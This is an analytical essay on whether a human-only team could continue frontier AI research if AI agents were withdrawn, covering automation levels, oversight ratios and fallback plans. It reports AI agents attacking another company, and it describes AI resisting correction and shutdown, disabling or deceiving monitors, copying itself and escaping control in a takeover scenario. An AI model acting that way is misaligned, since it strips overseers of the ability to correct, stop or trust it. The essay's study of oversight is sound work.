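# Whether a human-only team could meaningfully continue frontier AI research

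## What a human-only team would be, and what AI now does in AI research

Frontier AI research aims to produce AI systems more capable than any that exist, or to make such systems safe. For most of the field's history, people did every step of this work, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes at the start of *When AI builds itself*. That changed during 2026. At the leading companies, AI agents now write most of the code and do a growing share of the other work. Agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing code and then running it.

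If such a company had to switch off its research agents tomorrow, its staff would become a human-only team. They would keep their ordinary computers, software and chips, but would have no AI system to write code, run experiments or review work. What they could still do would depend on what they were asked to do, how much of the AI was removed, and which parts of the research the AI had been doing.

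A company might take this step by choice, under a government order, or because its agents had failed or lost its trust. OpenAI took a limited step in this direction in July 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company shut down the service that ran its training environments, restored it under heavier restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Other research continued, and OpenAI did not stop using agents, so the episode did not test what its staff could do alone.

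### Four jobs

"Continuing" can mean at least four things, and people who disagree sharply about whether a human-only team could continue frontier AI research may be using the word differently.

The least demanding task for a human-only team is to halt the agents and training runs and keep them halted. This requires authority, access to the machines and a good list of what is running, but very little research talent.

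Auditing means checking research results or processes that the checkers did not produce. The staff need expertise, time and usable records, but they do not need to be able to produce such results themselves at a similar rate.

In the slow programme, people continue doing research at a lower pace. The team needs every skill from picking a question to training a model, and a gap in any of them holds up all the later steps.

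Keeping up with rivals who still use AI is a separate goal, because it depends on speed as much as skill. A team could do respectable research slowly and still fall far behind them.

A team that can do one of these jobs may not be able to do another that seems easier. For example, it might be able to do new work on code that its own members wrote two years ago but be unable to audit what agents built last month.

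### How much goes, and where

A full withdrawal would remove every AI system that helps with research, while a partial one would leave the older models and be considerably less disruptive. OpenAI published figures on a case in which researchers turned to other models within a week. On 7 August 2026, it had early evidence that GPT-6 Astra, then its unreleased flagship, might have critical capabilities for cyberattack, and it confined the model to research environments with higher security. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the loss because those models had a much larger share to begin with. The parallel with a partial withdrawal is loose, because OpenAI counted chips used for experiments on the models, not the help researchers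 got from them.

Going back to much older models would hurt more, judging by OpenAI's surveys of its own staff. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes an internal poll in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. That choice is close to one about partial withdrawal, except that the older model came with an extra engineer. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, reports a separate survey that asked staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In answer to separate questions, the median respondent would give up 30 percent of the team's computing power or 40 percent of its people.

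Taken at face value, the responses imply that the typical respondent would rather be in a team of six with agents than in a team of ten without them. This is strong evidence that staff would hate to lose agents, but weaker evidence about how much the team of ten could get done, because the respondents have built their working habits around agents and three months is a short time to form new ones.

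The other distinction is between withdrawal at one company and withdrawal everywhere. If one company drops its agents, its rivals keep theirs. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's similar view of pauses in general, that a pause by a single laboratory would simply change who leads. If every company drops its agents, there are no AI-run rivals left and the fourth job disappears. The definition of frontier research also changes. Under a general withdrawal, a slow human programme that eventually builds something better than the existing models is frontier research by definition. At a lone company, the same programme might produce, after two years, a model that others had surpassed in the first, and only its safety work would still clearly count as frontier research.

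### The stages of research, and who does each

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) breaks AI research into a sequence from ideas through experiments to analysis. Adding the decision to train a large model at the end makes five stages, and the division of labour between humans and AI differs a lot from stage to stage.

People still largely choose the research questions, such as whether a different way of filtering the training text would make the model better at mathematics, or why it behaves oddly in one particular test. Chan and colleagues note, however, that AI systems can in some cases beat human experts at predicting which of two ideas will do better on benchmarks. In OpenAI's data up to August, high-level planning was a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. The researchers who handled pretraining (the first phase of training, on a very large amount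 of data) for GPT-6 Astra credited people with every idea they considered central. That changed slightly with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 18 November. Pretraining researchers described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said that an idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a modification. According to Infobae, their colleagues in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas behind both models.

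The shift is largest in code and data. By November 2026, Claude had written more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's numbers look much less impressive at first sight. In its November report, agents working without human help succeeded at only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models.

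The two figures come from different companies and measure different things, but they are consistent, because a model can write nearly every line while a person splits up the job, rejects a draft and asks again. The first figure measures who writes the code, and the second measures who can do the task unsupervised. The second is more informative about a human fallback because it gives some idea of how much human skill is still in daily use.

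The next step is to run the experiments, which use large numbers of specialised chips. A small experiment may need only a single command. For a large one, researchers have to spread the work over many machines, watch for signs of failure and sometimes intervene partway through, often by rule of thumb. Working on their own, OpenAI's agents had a success rate of 79 percent at monitoring experiments but only 35 percent at launching them.

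For a human-only team, the decline of office hours described in OpenAI's September account matters more than either percentage. Several teams used to hold these sessions to help colleagues with broken experiments. Attendance fell through 2026 as researchers took their problems to agents instead, and one team dropped its sessions for other work. If the agents became unavailable, that team's sessions would not be there either. Somebody could restart them, presumably within days, but the people who ran them would be out of practice with whatever had changed in the meantime.

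Interpreting results means working out whether an apparent gain is real, a fluke or a bug. AI systems already draw charts and pick out patterns across many runs. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives a success rate of 58 percent for analysis between August and October, compared with 69 percent for communication and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. It also lists weaknesses, including poor research judgement, poor planning of experiments, and work that seems complete but contains mistakes that people must fix.

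Last, someone decides whether to commit to a large training run, which ties up a lot of expensive computing power, and whether to deploy the resulting model. People still make these decisions. According to Pistillo and colleagues, they fall to senior staff, such as chief scientists, chief executives and safety committees.

If the agents were switched off tomorrow, the staff would lose least at the start and end of the research process and most in the middle. But the start and end would still be affected. Coding agents have cut the time it takes to try out an experimental tool from several days to one, and a researcher who can try fewer things has less evidence for choosing the next question.

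### The automation levels

The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much of a research task it handles. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, has developed a scale to measure the latter, with six automation levels from AL0 to AL5. At AL0, people work without AI. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", which means it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, according to the definition quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. At AL5, AI finds a problem, decides how to address it, builds and tests a solution, and puts it into use without human involvement.

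Anthropic applied the scale to itself in September 2026, using a prototype index it built from Slack messages and other internal records, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, including the 26 percent that Claude led, so roughly two thirds was at AL3. Anthropic placed none of the measured work at AL5.

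A human-only team does all its work at AL0. If Anthropic stopped using AI entirely, more than nine tenths of the measured work would therefore drop by at least three levels at once.

Pistillo and colleagues separate doing the work from approving it, which the scale does not. They track the handover of execution, review and decision-making to AI. They consider the handover of execution close to complete. Review is well advanced, with people looking at only a tiny share of what the agents do, and decision-making is the least advanced. This split is at least as useful as the levels for the four jobs, since a company could have handed over nearly all its coding and still be able to stop.

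### The volume of agent work

According to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. OpenAI instead compares the hours its agents run with the hours its research staff work. Before June 2026, the agents' total was still lower. By mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday, and in November it reported 5.7.

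The two figures may have different denominators, so the near doubling in about two months may not accurately measure the growth. Infobae gives the 5.7 as agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, weekends included. If that is right, and the researchers work a five-day week, 5.7 would be equivalent to about 8 on the August measure, and the growth would be steeper than the published figures suggest. Pistillo and colleagues use both wordings in the same paper, so it doesn't settle which denominator is correct.

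Use also varies widely among researchers. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Switching the agents off would be a nuisance for some researchers, while others would lose most of what they now do all day.

### How far to trust the figures

Nearly all of these numbers come from companies that sell the systems, and nearly all measure activity. In the Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) interpreted OpenAI's August figure as more than three days of research output for every day that people work, which is more than OpenAI had claimed. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, and it counts toward the total whether or not the agent succeeds. Agents often fail at longer tasks. In October they succeeded alone at an estimated 46 percent of tasks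 that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight, up from 23 and 13 percent in March. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that part of this improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

The grading has problems too. For the September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed at least one human intervention.

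If AI writes 90 percent of code, engineers probably become less than twice as productive, not ten times as the figure might suggest, according to an October 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The post's reasoning was that AI lets people produce a lot of very low-value code with little effort. That estimate was a guess, but the reasoning holds whatever the right number is. The pace of research as a whole is measured separately, and the research group METR put Anthropic's at around twice that of a year earlier, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported.

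Outside checks on the agents' work are scarce. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes one from November, in which Kelly Hong tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees. Epoch studies AI but does not train frontier models, so the result applies only partly to frontier AI research. It fits OpenAI researchers' reports that agents do a great deal of work and people still have to review it.

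It is much less certain how long people will keep choosing the direction of research. One OpenAI researcher said they had no confidence that the human advantage in ideas would last. In one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful contribution was to set the direction. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for a person to respond. Pistillo and colleagues expect such delays, together with competition, to push companies to hand over the remaining steps to AI as well.

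## The case that the human fallback is an illusion

A company that relies on AI agents can still have a human fallback on paper. It can list the staff who know how to do the work themselves, keep older models in storage and write a rule for when to halt. Sceptics expect such arrangements to fail as soon as the company needs them. At full strength, their argument goes like this:

1. AI agents produce more than people can read.
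2. The agents' work arrives faster than people can think it through.
3. People therefore inherit code, data and models that they do not understand.
4. People who stop doing the work lose the skill to do it.
5. Rivals do not wait, so a company will put off using its fallback and cannot afford to use it for long.
6. Therefore a fallback that exists on paper fails when the company calls on it.

Most people who defend these premises hold only some of them. They also differ on whether they mean current research or research after AI has taken over the rest of the process.

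### More than people can read

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (2026), Simon Lermen of the AI safety programme MATS estimates how far the agents' output could exceed what people can read. Lermen assumes 10,000 agents, each writing 1,000 tokens a second. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. The speed is based on Nvidia's published figure for its Blackwell chips running Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model. Together the agents would write 10 million tokens a second, or 864 billion a day, which Lermen rounds to 10^12.

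The human side of the comparison is 1,000 researchers who each read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week. Together they can read 600 million words a week, or about 86 million a day averaged over seven days, which rounds to 10^8. Lermen counts a token as a word, so the agents write about 10,000 times as much as the researchers can read.

The estimate overstates how much the researchers could read, because it assumes they spend the whole working week reading and never stop to think. But it probably also overstates how much they would need to read, because it counts everything the agents write, including drafts and reasoning that led nowhere, and assumes all 10,000 agents write at full speed day and night. Lermen accepts that individual agents will sometimes wait for results, but expects the company to give their chips to other agents in the meantime.

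The gap should also widen. If the number of agents grows as fast as the world's AI computing capacity, which has doubled every seven months since 2022, Lermen's ratio will reach about a million by September 2030.

Lermen argues that if other AI systems summarized the output for people, they would have to shrink it about ten-thousandfold. The company would also need an AI overseer it could trust, which alignment research has not yet produced. Some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but this works only while models reason in readable text. Lermen points to research on models that reason in internal numbers instead, and suggests that automated researchers working on efficiency might adopt such methods.

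Companies already depend heavily on this kind of filtering. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from company reports that people review less than 0.01 percent of agent activity. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on the most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts per thousand, so people read at most one in a million of all transcripts. This is weak evidence for the premise, because fifty a week presumably reflects how many people Anthropic has assigned to the job, and its staff could read far more.

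### The estimate against a real run

In September 2026 OpenAI set its agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for about ninety years. The problem is whether the standard equations for fluid motion can break down even when the motion starts smoothly. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the answer had about 10,000 agents working at once, the same number as Lermen's, and wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. Pistillo and colleagues, who use the same figures, estimate that reading all of it would take one person 3,500 to 4,500 years full-time.

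The comparison below is arithmetic from those totals. Neither OpenAI nor Apollo published the rate per agent or the ratio.

| | Lermen's estimate | Navier–Stokes run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Tokens per agent per second | 1,000 | about 41 |
| Tokens per day | about 860 billion | about 35 billion |
| Words that 1,000 researchers can read per day | about 86 million | about 86 million |
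| Ratio, at one word per token | about 10,000 | about 400 |
| Ratio, at 0.75 words per token | about 7,500 | about 300 |

So the ratio falls from about 10,000 to about 300, mostly because the agents wrote far more slowly than Lermen assumed. Agents spend time running code, looking things up and waiting for one another, and OpenAI's model may well be slower than Llama 4 Maverick. The 41 tokens a second is only an average, since OpenAI moved more agents onto the problem during the run, and an agent may have written faster while it was actively writing. The ratio depends only on the total output and the hours, not on the number of agents.

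The ratio for a whole company could be higher than 300, because that figure comes from one project. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems OpenAI gave them. If that took roughly the same 88 hours, the ratio for the whole effort was about 700.

The original estimate looks about thirty times too high for 2026. But even at the corrected ratio of 300, a thousand people reading full time would need about three years to read what the agents wrote in less than four days. The premise therefore still holds, as Lermen expected it would with much smaller numbers. At Lermen's rate of growth, the ratio would pass 10,000 after about another three years.

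### Faster than people can think

A company could reduce the reading problem by hiring more readers, but that would help much less with serial speed, which is how fast one line of thought advances. A thousand people do not understand a difficult result a thousand times sooner than one person. If another group of agents had started building on the Navier–Stokes proof as soon as it was finished, mathematicians could have been several results behind before they understood the first.

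Joe Benton, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in September, said in an interview for Reuters' *Ten days that changed course of AI* (2026) that there was "no way to oversee" AI systems "at the scale at which we're training them". If companies carried on, he said, people would not see problems fast enough to fix them. Benton knew the subject first-hand, having co-written Anthropic's April report on agents that do alignment research on their own. He already held this view while at the company, where he called a public warning by Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just quit, "broadly accurate" (Fortune, 2026). But he gave no figures, so his remarks cannot settle how large the problem is.

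Lermen expects the pace to keep rising because AI research improves the AI that does the research. In the simplest model, capability C grows at a rate proportional to its current level, so dC/dt = kC and growth is exponential, with C(t) = C₀e^(kt). Two trends were already exponential before agents did much of the work. The computing power available to AI companies doubles about every seven months, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Together they double effective computing power about every 3.7 months, because the two rates add (1/7 + 1/8 ≈ 1/3.7).

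In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider what might happen once AI does all the research. On their central estimates, the pace could rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so that a year of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. This assumes that extra research effort keeps yielding as much progress as it has in the past, and that no other bottleneck appears. They list several possible bottlenecks, including training runs that take three months or more. Runs that long would give people some time to think, but they note that companies might avoid the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model.

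### What people inherit

In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, OpenAI warned that people could find themselves "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand", a line that Pistillo and colleagues quote. The warning is about companies pursuing recursive self-improvement without enough care. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build their own successors. The same post states that the fully autonomous version "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. OpenAI therefore accepts that people may lose their understanding of the research in the future, but has not reported that its own staff already have.

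A milder version of the problem exists now. Pistillo and colleagues cite a February 2026 document in which Anthropic concedes that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". They expect the problem to worsen once agents also choose the research priorities, because people may then lose track of which goals the agents are pursuing, as well as how they are pursuing them.

OpenAI's leaders have made similar remarks about the models themselves. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that it was getting harder to understand exactly how capable AI is. In November its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that systems "vastly beyond our understanding" may also be beyond human control, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports.

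Pachocki and Altman are talking about people failing to understand the models, but the case against a human fallback depends more on people failing to understand the code and the records. Researchers have never fully understood why a trained neural network gives the answers it does, and the field advanced anyway. A team that did not understand its own training code would be in much more trouble, because it could not reliably find a bug or tell a real improvement from a fault in the test.

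Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that people who do less of the research could lose both the "opportunities and expertise" they need to find and fix problems. Lermen adds that people become complacent and stop double-checking after the first few results check out. Psychologists had documented this pattern in other kinds of automation well before AI agents existed. Complacency can probably set in within weeks, while engineers' skills would take longer to fade. A company's reviewers might therefore become careless some time before they became incapable, and the two problems need different remedies.

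Pistillo and colleagues also hold the premise about rivals, that as agents speed up the rest of the process, every step people keep for themselves means more lost time. OpenAI said its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came at a "real competitive cost".

### Plans that fail in use

The argument's conclusion is about plans such as version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The framework commits OpenAI to halt development if its models cross a "Critical" threshold for self-improvement before adequate safeguards are in place. A model could cross that threshold by being an AI researcher of superhuman ability, or by letting OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and keep up that pace for several months.

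A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that both tests "fire too late". This seems right about the speed test. If each generation took four weeks, a company that waited three months to be sure would have built about three new generations by the time the rule required it to stop.

Pistillo and colleagues give a similar example about staffing. If an incident set off 5,000 flags and reviewers kept to 50 a week, they would need 100 weeks to clear the backlog. Pistillo and colleagues concede that a company could speed up its reviews in an emergency, but doubt that this would be enough in a severe one.

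Both examples show how a plan can look sound and still fail, but they do not prove that every plan must fail. OpenAI could set an earlier trigger, and Anthropic could train more reviewers before it needed them. Either change would take time or money, so the argument depends on the premise about rivals.

### When going back stops being an option

Lermen also describes a failure that could remove the fallback altogether. At present, a company that finds something wrong with a model can retrain it, go back to an earlier one or pause. Lermen argues that after an "unrecoverable alignment failure" it isn't clear that any of these options would remain, because the AI could resist correction and prevent its own replacement.

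A lot has to go wrong before this can happen. The AI has to be far more capable than people in general, and it has to seek power and its own survival. Its developers have to miss this because the summaries they read leave out too much and their alignment methods have produced only superficial good behaviour. The AI then has to disable the monitors or feed them false data.

Even in Lermen's own illustrative scenario, the options close gradually:

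- While the AI runs only in its developer's data centres, staff could in principle shut those down, provided that a shutdown mechanism exists and the AI has not disabled the oversight that would prompt them to use it.
- The AI then acquires money, rents computers elsewhere and copies itself onto them, so that closing one site is no longer enough.
- It breaks into rival companies' data centres and slows their work, though coordinated human action could still turn it off.
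- Finally it uses robots to maintain its data centres, secures its own electricity and releases a virus that makes a coordinated shutdown less likely. Only here does Lermen call the failure fully unrecoverable.

Lermen points out that AI systems have already disabled oversight, acquired cryptocurrency and copied themselves to other servers, though each in isolation. Taking over whole data centres unnoticed would need very advanced cyberattacks, and current models cannot automate the supply chain for robots. For most of the scenario, people could still switch the systems off, but they lose because they do not notice or do not act together. The claim that the human fallback is an illusion is therefore less absolute than it sounds, though this is hardly reassuring if the monitors fail first.

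Pistillo and colleagues describe how a company could lose the option of reverting even if the AI never escapes. A misaligned agent that helps to train its successor could pass on its misalignment, and the successor could do the same. A company that eventually discovered the problem would not know how many generations to go back. Some evidence supports this worry. Standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from one that Anthropic had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Still, if the company had kept models from the years when people did nearly all the work, a team could start again from one of those, though it would lose a great deal of progress.

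### From "cannot read everything" to "can do nothing"

Suppose that all five premises are true. People then cannot read everything the agents produce, and they cannot match the agents' pace. This rules out keeping up with rivals who still use AI, and any audit that would consist of reading the whole record. It does not yet rule out stopping the agents, auditing selected results or running a slow programme. To conclude that people could do nothing useful, the argument needs further premises:

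- The stop itself fails, or comes too late to matter.
- People cannot check a result without reading most of the work behind it.
- A human-only team has to continue from the agents' latest work and cannot restart from something older that it understands.
- Skills that have faded do not return within a useful time.
- Research has no value unless it keeps level with the fastest rival.

Each of these claims could be false even if agents wrote a million words for every word that people read. The figures for volume and speed also apply only while the agents are running. If a company switches the agents off, the backlog stops growing. Its staff might never read all of it, but they could spend months on the most important part.

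The Navier–Stokes run is a counterexample to the premise about checking. Its 130 billion tokens led to one proof, which GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours translating into Lean and verifying. Lean is a language for writing proofs that ordinary software can check step by step, so a human-only team could rerun the check. People still have to confirm that the Lean version states the original problem correctly, but they don't have to read the agents' messages to learn whether the proof holds.

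Lermen reasonably answers that mathematics and code are unusually easy to score. Alignment research mostly lacks easily scored tests, and researchers have no agreed measure of whether a model is deceptive. The premise about checking is therefore much more plausible for safety research than for mathematics. This is a problem because safety is the most likely reason for a company to withdraw its agents.

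Pistillo and colleagues do not seem to believe people would be helpless. They want companies to tell governments how much research and decision-making they have handed to AI, so officials can intervene in time, with shutdown orders if necessary.

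## The case that people need only a few narrow abilities

The case for a human fallback is that it can be useful without matching the agents. When a company switches off its agents, its staff need only stop the work, check the results that matter and keep some research going at their own pace. This takes much less than redoing everything the agents did.

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) come close to stating this view in full in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. The two Purdue University researchers gave groups of off-the-shelf agents a field or topic and told them to make progress. Within weeks the agents had written so many notes, proofs and draft papers that the researchers expect to need months to review them all. They accept that people will not keep up, but argue that people can fall far behind and still be in control. People still decide how chess programs are used, for example, even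 though the programs long ago became too strong for any human player. On their account, control requires people who set the goals of a run and can stop it, and enough experts to audit a sample of the results, notice an error that many results share and judge where the work should go.

But they were writing about science in general, and they assume the agents keep running. Their version of control also relies partly on agents reviewing other agents' work, which a human-only team would have to do without. Applying their view to withdrawal therefore means reconstructing the argument from their paper and from proposals others made for other purposes.

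### The minimum for each job

The table is part of that reconstruction, and its staffing numbers are rough. It omits keeping up with rivals who still use AI, because the argument excludes that job from the start.

| | Halting | Auditing | Slow programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What is running, where, and what depends on it | The field, well enough to tell a sound result from a bad one | Every stage, from picking a question to training a model |
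| Authority | To stop any run without asking the people who want it finished | To see all the records and hold up a release | To choose projects and claim chips for them |
| Tools | Controls that the agents cannot alter, and an independent list of jobs | Saved code, data and logs, and chips to rerun experiments | Code that the team understands, data and chips |
| Numbers | About 10 | Probably dozens, a few in each speciality | About 20 to repeat a known model, hundreds to lead the field |
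| Not needed | Any understanding of the results | The ability to produce results at the agents' rate | The agents' volume or speed |

The figure for halting is based on having two people on duty at all hours, which takes 336 hours a week, or eight to nine full-time jobs before holidays and illness. Ten people with the right controls could switch off the 30,000 or so agents on Anthropic's main platform without understanding what any of them was doing, provided somebody noticed the trouble in time. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments work with companies and data-centre operators on ways to pause specific AI research workloads. That would give a second group of people a way to stop the research without shutting down everything else in the data centre.

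Auditors need to know a good deal more. Chan, Padarath and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. This requires both the expertise to spot a bad result and the authority to act on it, for example by delaying a release. They also distinguish a company's capacity for oversight from the oversight it achieves, since it can employ excellent reviewers and give them no time. Chan, Winter and colleagues propose embedding independent auditors or supervisors in certain AI companies, and compare this with the American nuclear regulator's use of resident inspectors at power plants, who do not have to be able to run a reactor alone.

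A slow programme has to cover every stage of research, but it doesn't have to do as much work as AI agents would. A human-only team could test one idea where agents would have tried a hundred, and still learn something about that idea.

### Easier to check than to produce

In October 2026, Meta researchers published a test of agents that build benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for measuring what AI can do. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the flaws. One agent cited a chapter of a textbook on causal inference, but the file it had saved was the home page of a school of public health. In another example, notes in the supposedly neutral evidence files gave away the answers. An AI judge caught both flaws, but a person who opened the files could have caught them in minutes, far less time than it would have taken to build the benchmark by hand.

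Agents' work can also be easier to audit than the same work by a person, because agents produce logs, written reasoning and other intermediate outputs, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out. They compare automation with the move from assembly code to higher-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend. Most programmers never need to read the machine code their software turns into because the tools that produce it rarely go wrong, but nobody can yet say that research agents are as reliable.

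Some faults are much harder to find than a wrong file. One benchmark in Meta's study consists of bugs that let a training run finish normally but make the resulting model worse, so no error message shows where to look. OpenAI's engineers had a similar problem while training GPT-4.5, which the company released in early 2025. They saw several faults with different symptoms and voted on the likely cause. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-generated notes on an OpenAI podcast, the real cause got the fewest votes. It was a bug in a simple summation function in PyTorch, a widely used software library, and fixing it cleared up the other symptoms too.

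The claim that checking is easier than finding also compares people with other people, not with agents. A mathematician may check a proof faster than a colleague could have found it and still be much slower than the agents. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents produced results faster than the two could review them, and part of the output remains unchecked. The argument supports auditing a chosen part of the work, but gives no reason to expect that people could check all of it.

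### What people built without agents

People have recently done frontier AI research with little or no help from AI. Anthropic describes 2021 to 2023, when it built the first Claude, as a time when people wrote code and documents on laptops. Over the next two years, staff used chatbots to write short pieces of code, which they copied into their own files. Before February 2025, Claude still wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged.

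Meta's OPT-175B shows what such a project took. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes training the model on 992 chips. The model has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the paper has 19 authors. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. At each of these restarts, the team paused the run, tested the machines to find the bad ones, removed them and resumed from the last saved checkpoint.

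The loss, a measure of the model's errors that should fall during training, also shot up at times. The team found they could recover by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step. They tried other remedies, including a different training algorithm, which they dropped when progress stalled. They published their logbook, so another team could see which problems came up and how the engineers responded.

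The count of nineteen authors is only a rough guide to the size of the team, because it leaves out the people who built the chips, the data centre and much of the borrowed software. More importantly, OPT-175B did not lead the field. Its designers largely followed the recipe for GPT-3, which OpenAI had published two years earlier, and their model roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 tasks and did worse on 3. OPT-175B is therefore good evidence that a small team can repeat a known result by hand.

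Building GPT-4.5 took far more people than rebuilding an older model would. According to the Deciphr AI notes, it needed hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort, and work began about a year before the training run. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* reports an estimate by Alex Paino, who led machine learning for GPT-4.5's pretraining, that rebuilding GPT-4 after that work would take five to ten people. His colleague Daniel Selsam said that just knowing someone else had done something made it "immensely easier" to do.

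Selsam's point supports the human-only team's case more than the headcounts do. If agents have shown that a method works, people will still know that it works after the agents are gone. They can skip most of the dead ends and rebuild the method more slowly. However, Paino's five to ten people would have had, and understood, the tools and know-how from a much larger project. A team that inherits code written by agents may not understand it.

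### Time to find out what went wrong

A company that withdraws its agents because something went wrong needs to find out why, and may not need a better model for a while. Anthropic has argued for having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that alignment research and society can keep up, in a passage quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Anthropic did not propose that people do the research alone in the meantime, but its reasoning still applies, because a diagnosis made at human speed can be useful even if the investigators are nowhere near the frontier.

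Suppose a company has kept 64 successive versions of a model and knows that the latest one misbehaves. If the fault never went away once it had appeared, staff could find the version where it began in six tests by repeatedly testing the middle version and discarding half of the range. A few people could then study what changed just before that version. But if the test cannot detect the fault reliably, as recently happened with standard tests on a deliberately misaligned model, the search could lead them to the wrong version, and more staff would not fix that.

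### Going back to older models

A company could limit its use of AI without giving it up entirely, and Anthropic's history of its own working methods suggests some ways to do this. A company could go back to the coding agents of 2025, which edited whole files, or to the chatbots before them. People had to copy the chatbots' code across by hand, so they at least saw every piece of it.

An older model is attractive because people know more about it. It has been in use for longer, more of its faults have been found, and it is probably worse at hiding misconduct. It could summarise logs, explain unfamiliar code and do some of the tedious parts of an audit. Using one would relax the human-only condition, which most companies would presumably prefer, even though OpenAI's staff valued the newest models so highly.

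How far back to go depends on the reason for the withdrawal. After a simple outage, almost any earlier model will do. If the company suspects misalignment, it should trust only models from before the problem could have started, though it may not know when that was. Older models are easier to trust in this case but less helpful. Gusev and Bernal Neira also warn that models trained on similar data share errors, so an old model might overlook the same mistake that a newer one made. That is a good reason to keep people in the audit, whichever model they use.

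To serve as even a partial fallback, an older model also has to work when the company needs it. That requires its weights (the trained parameters), software that still runs it on current chips, and staff who remember how to use it.

### Improving together

The plans so far aim to preserve human ability, but Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, want to increase it. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, they propose that companies stop aiming for AI that improves itself without people and instead train AI to do research with them. People and AI would work together at every stage, including choosing problems, designing experiments, analysing errors and developing safety methods. Weston and Foerster call this co-improvement because each side is supposed to make the other more capable. They expect it to be safer than full automation because people can steer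 at each step, and faster because people and AI are good at different things.

Their ideal is a researcher with as much AI help as possible, which is nearly the opposite of a human-only team, and they did not intend the proposal as a fallback. It is still relevant because someone who chooses problems and argues about results every day will be better prepared to work without AI than someone who only approves the AI's work.

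The Meta benchmark study tested part of this idea. Li and colleagues had an agent build benchmarks of ten tasks over ten rounds, with varying amounts of human direction. The agent's own model and others then attempted the tasks, and a lower score meant a harder benchmark. With no direction, the agent's own model, Muse Spark 1.1, scored 90 out of 100, so the benchmark was too easy to be much use. When a person supplied one sentence on what to test (whether authors' replies to reviewers resolve the criticism), the score was 84.4. With a detailed specification and a list of sources, it fell to 43.5. A model that had not helped build the tasks scored 80, 81 and 39.1 in the same three conditions, so the single sentence did not make the benchmark harder for that model.

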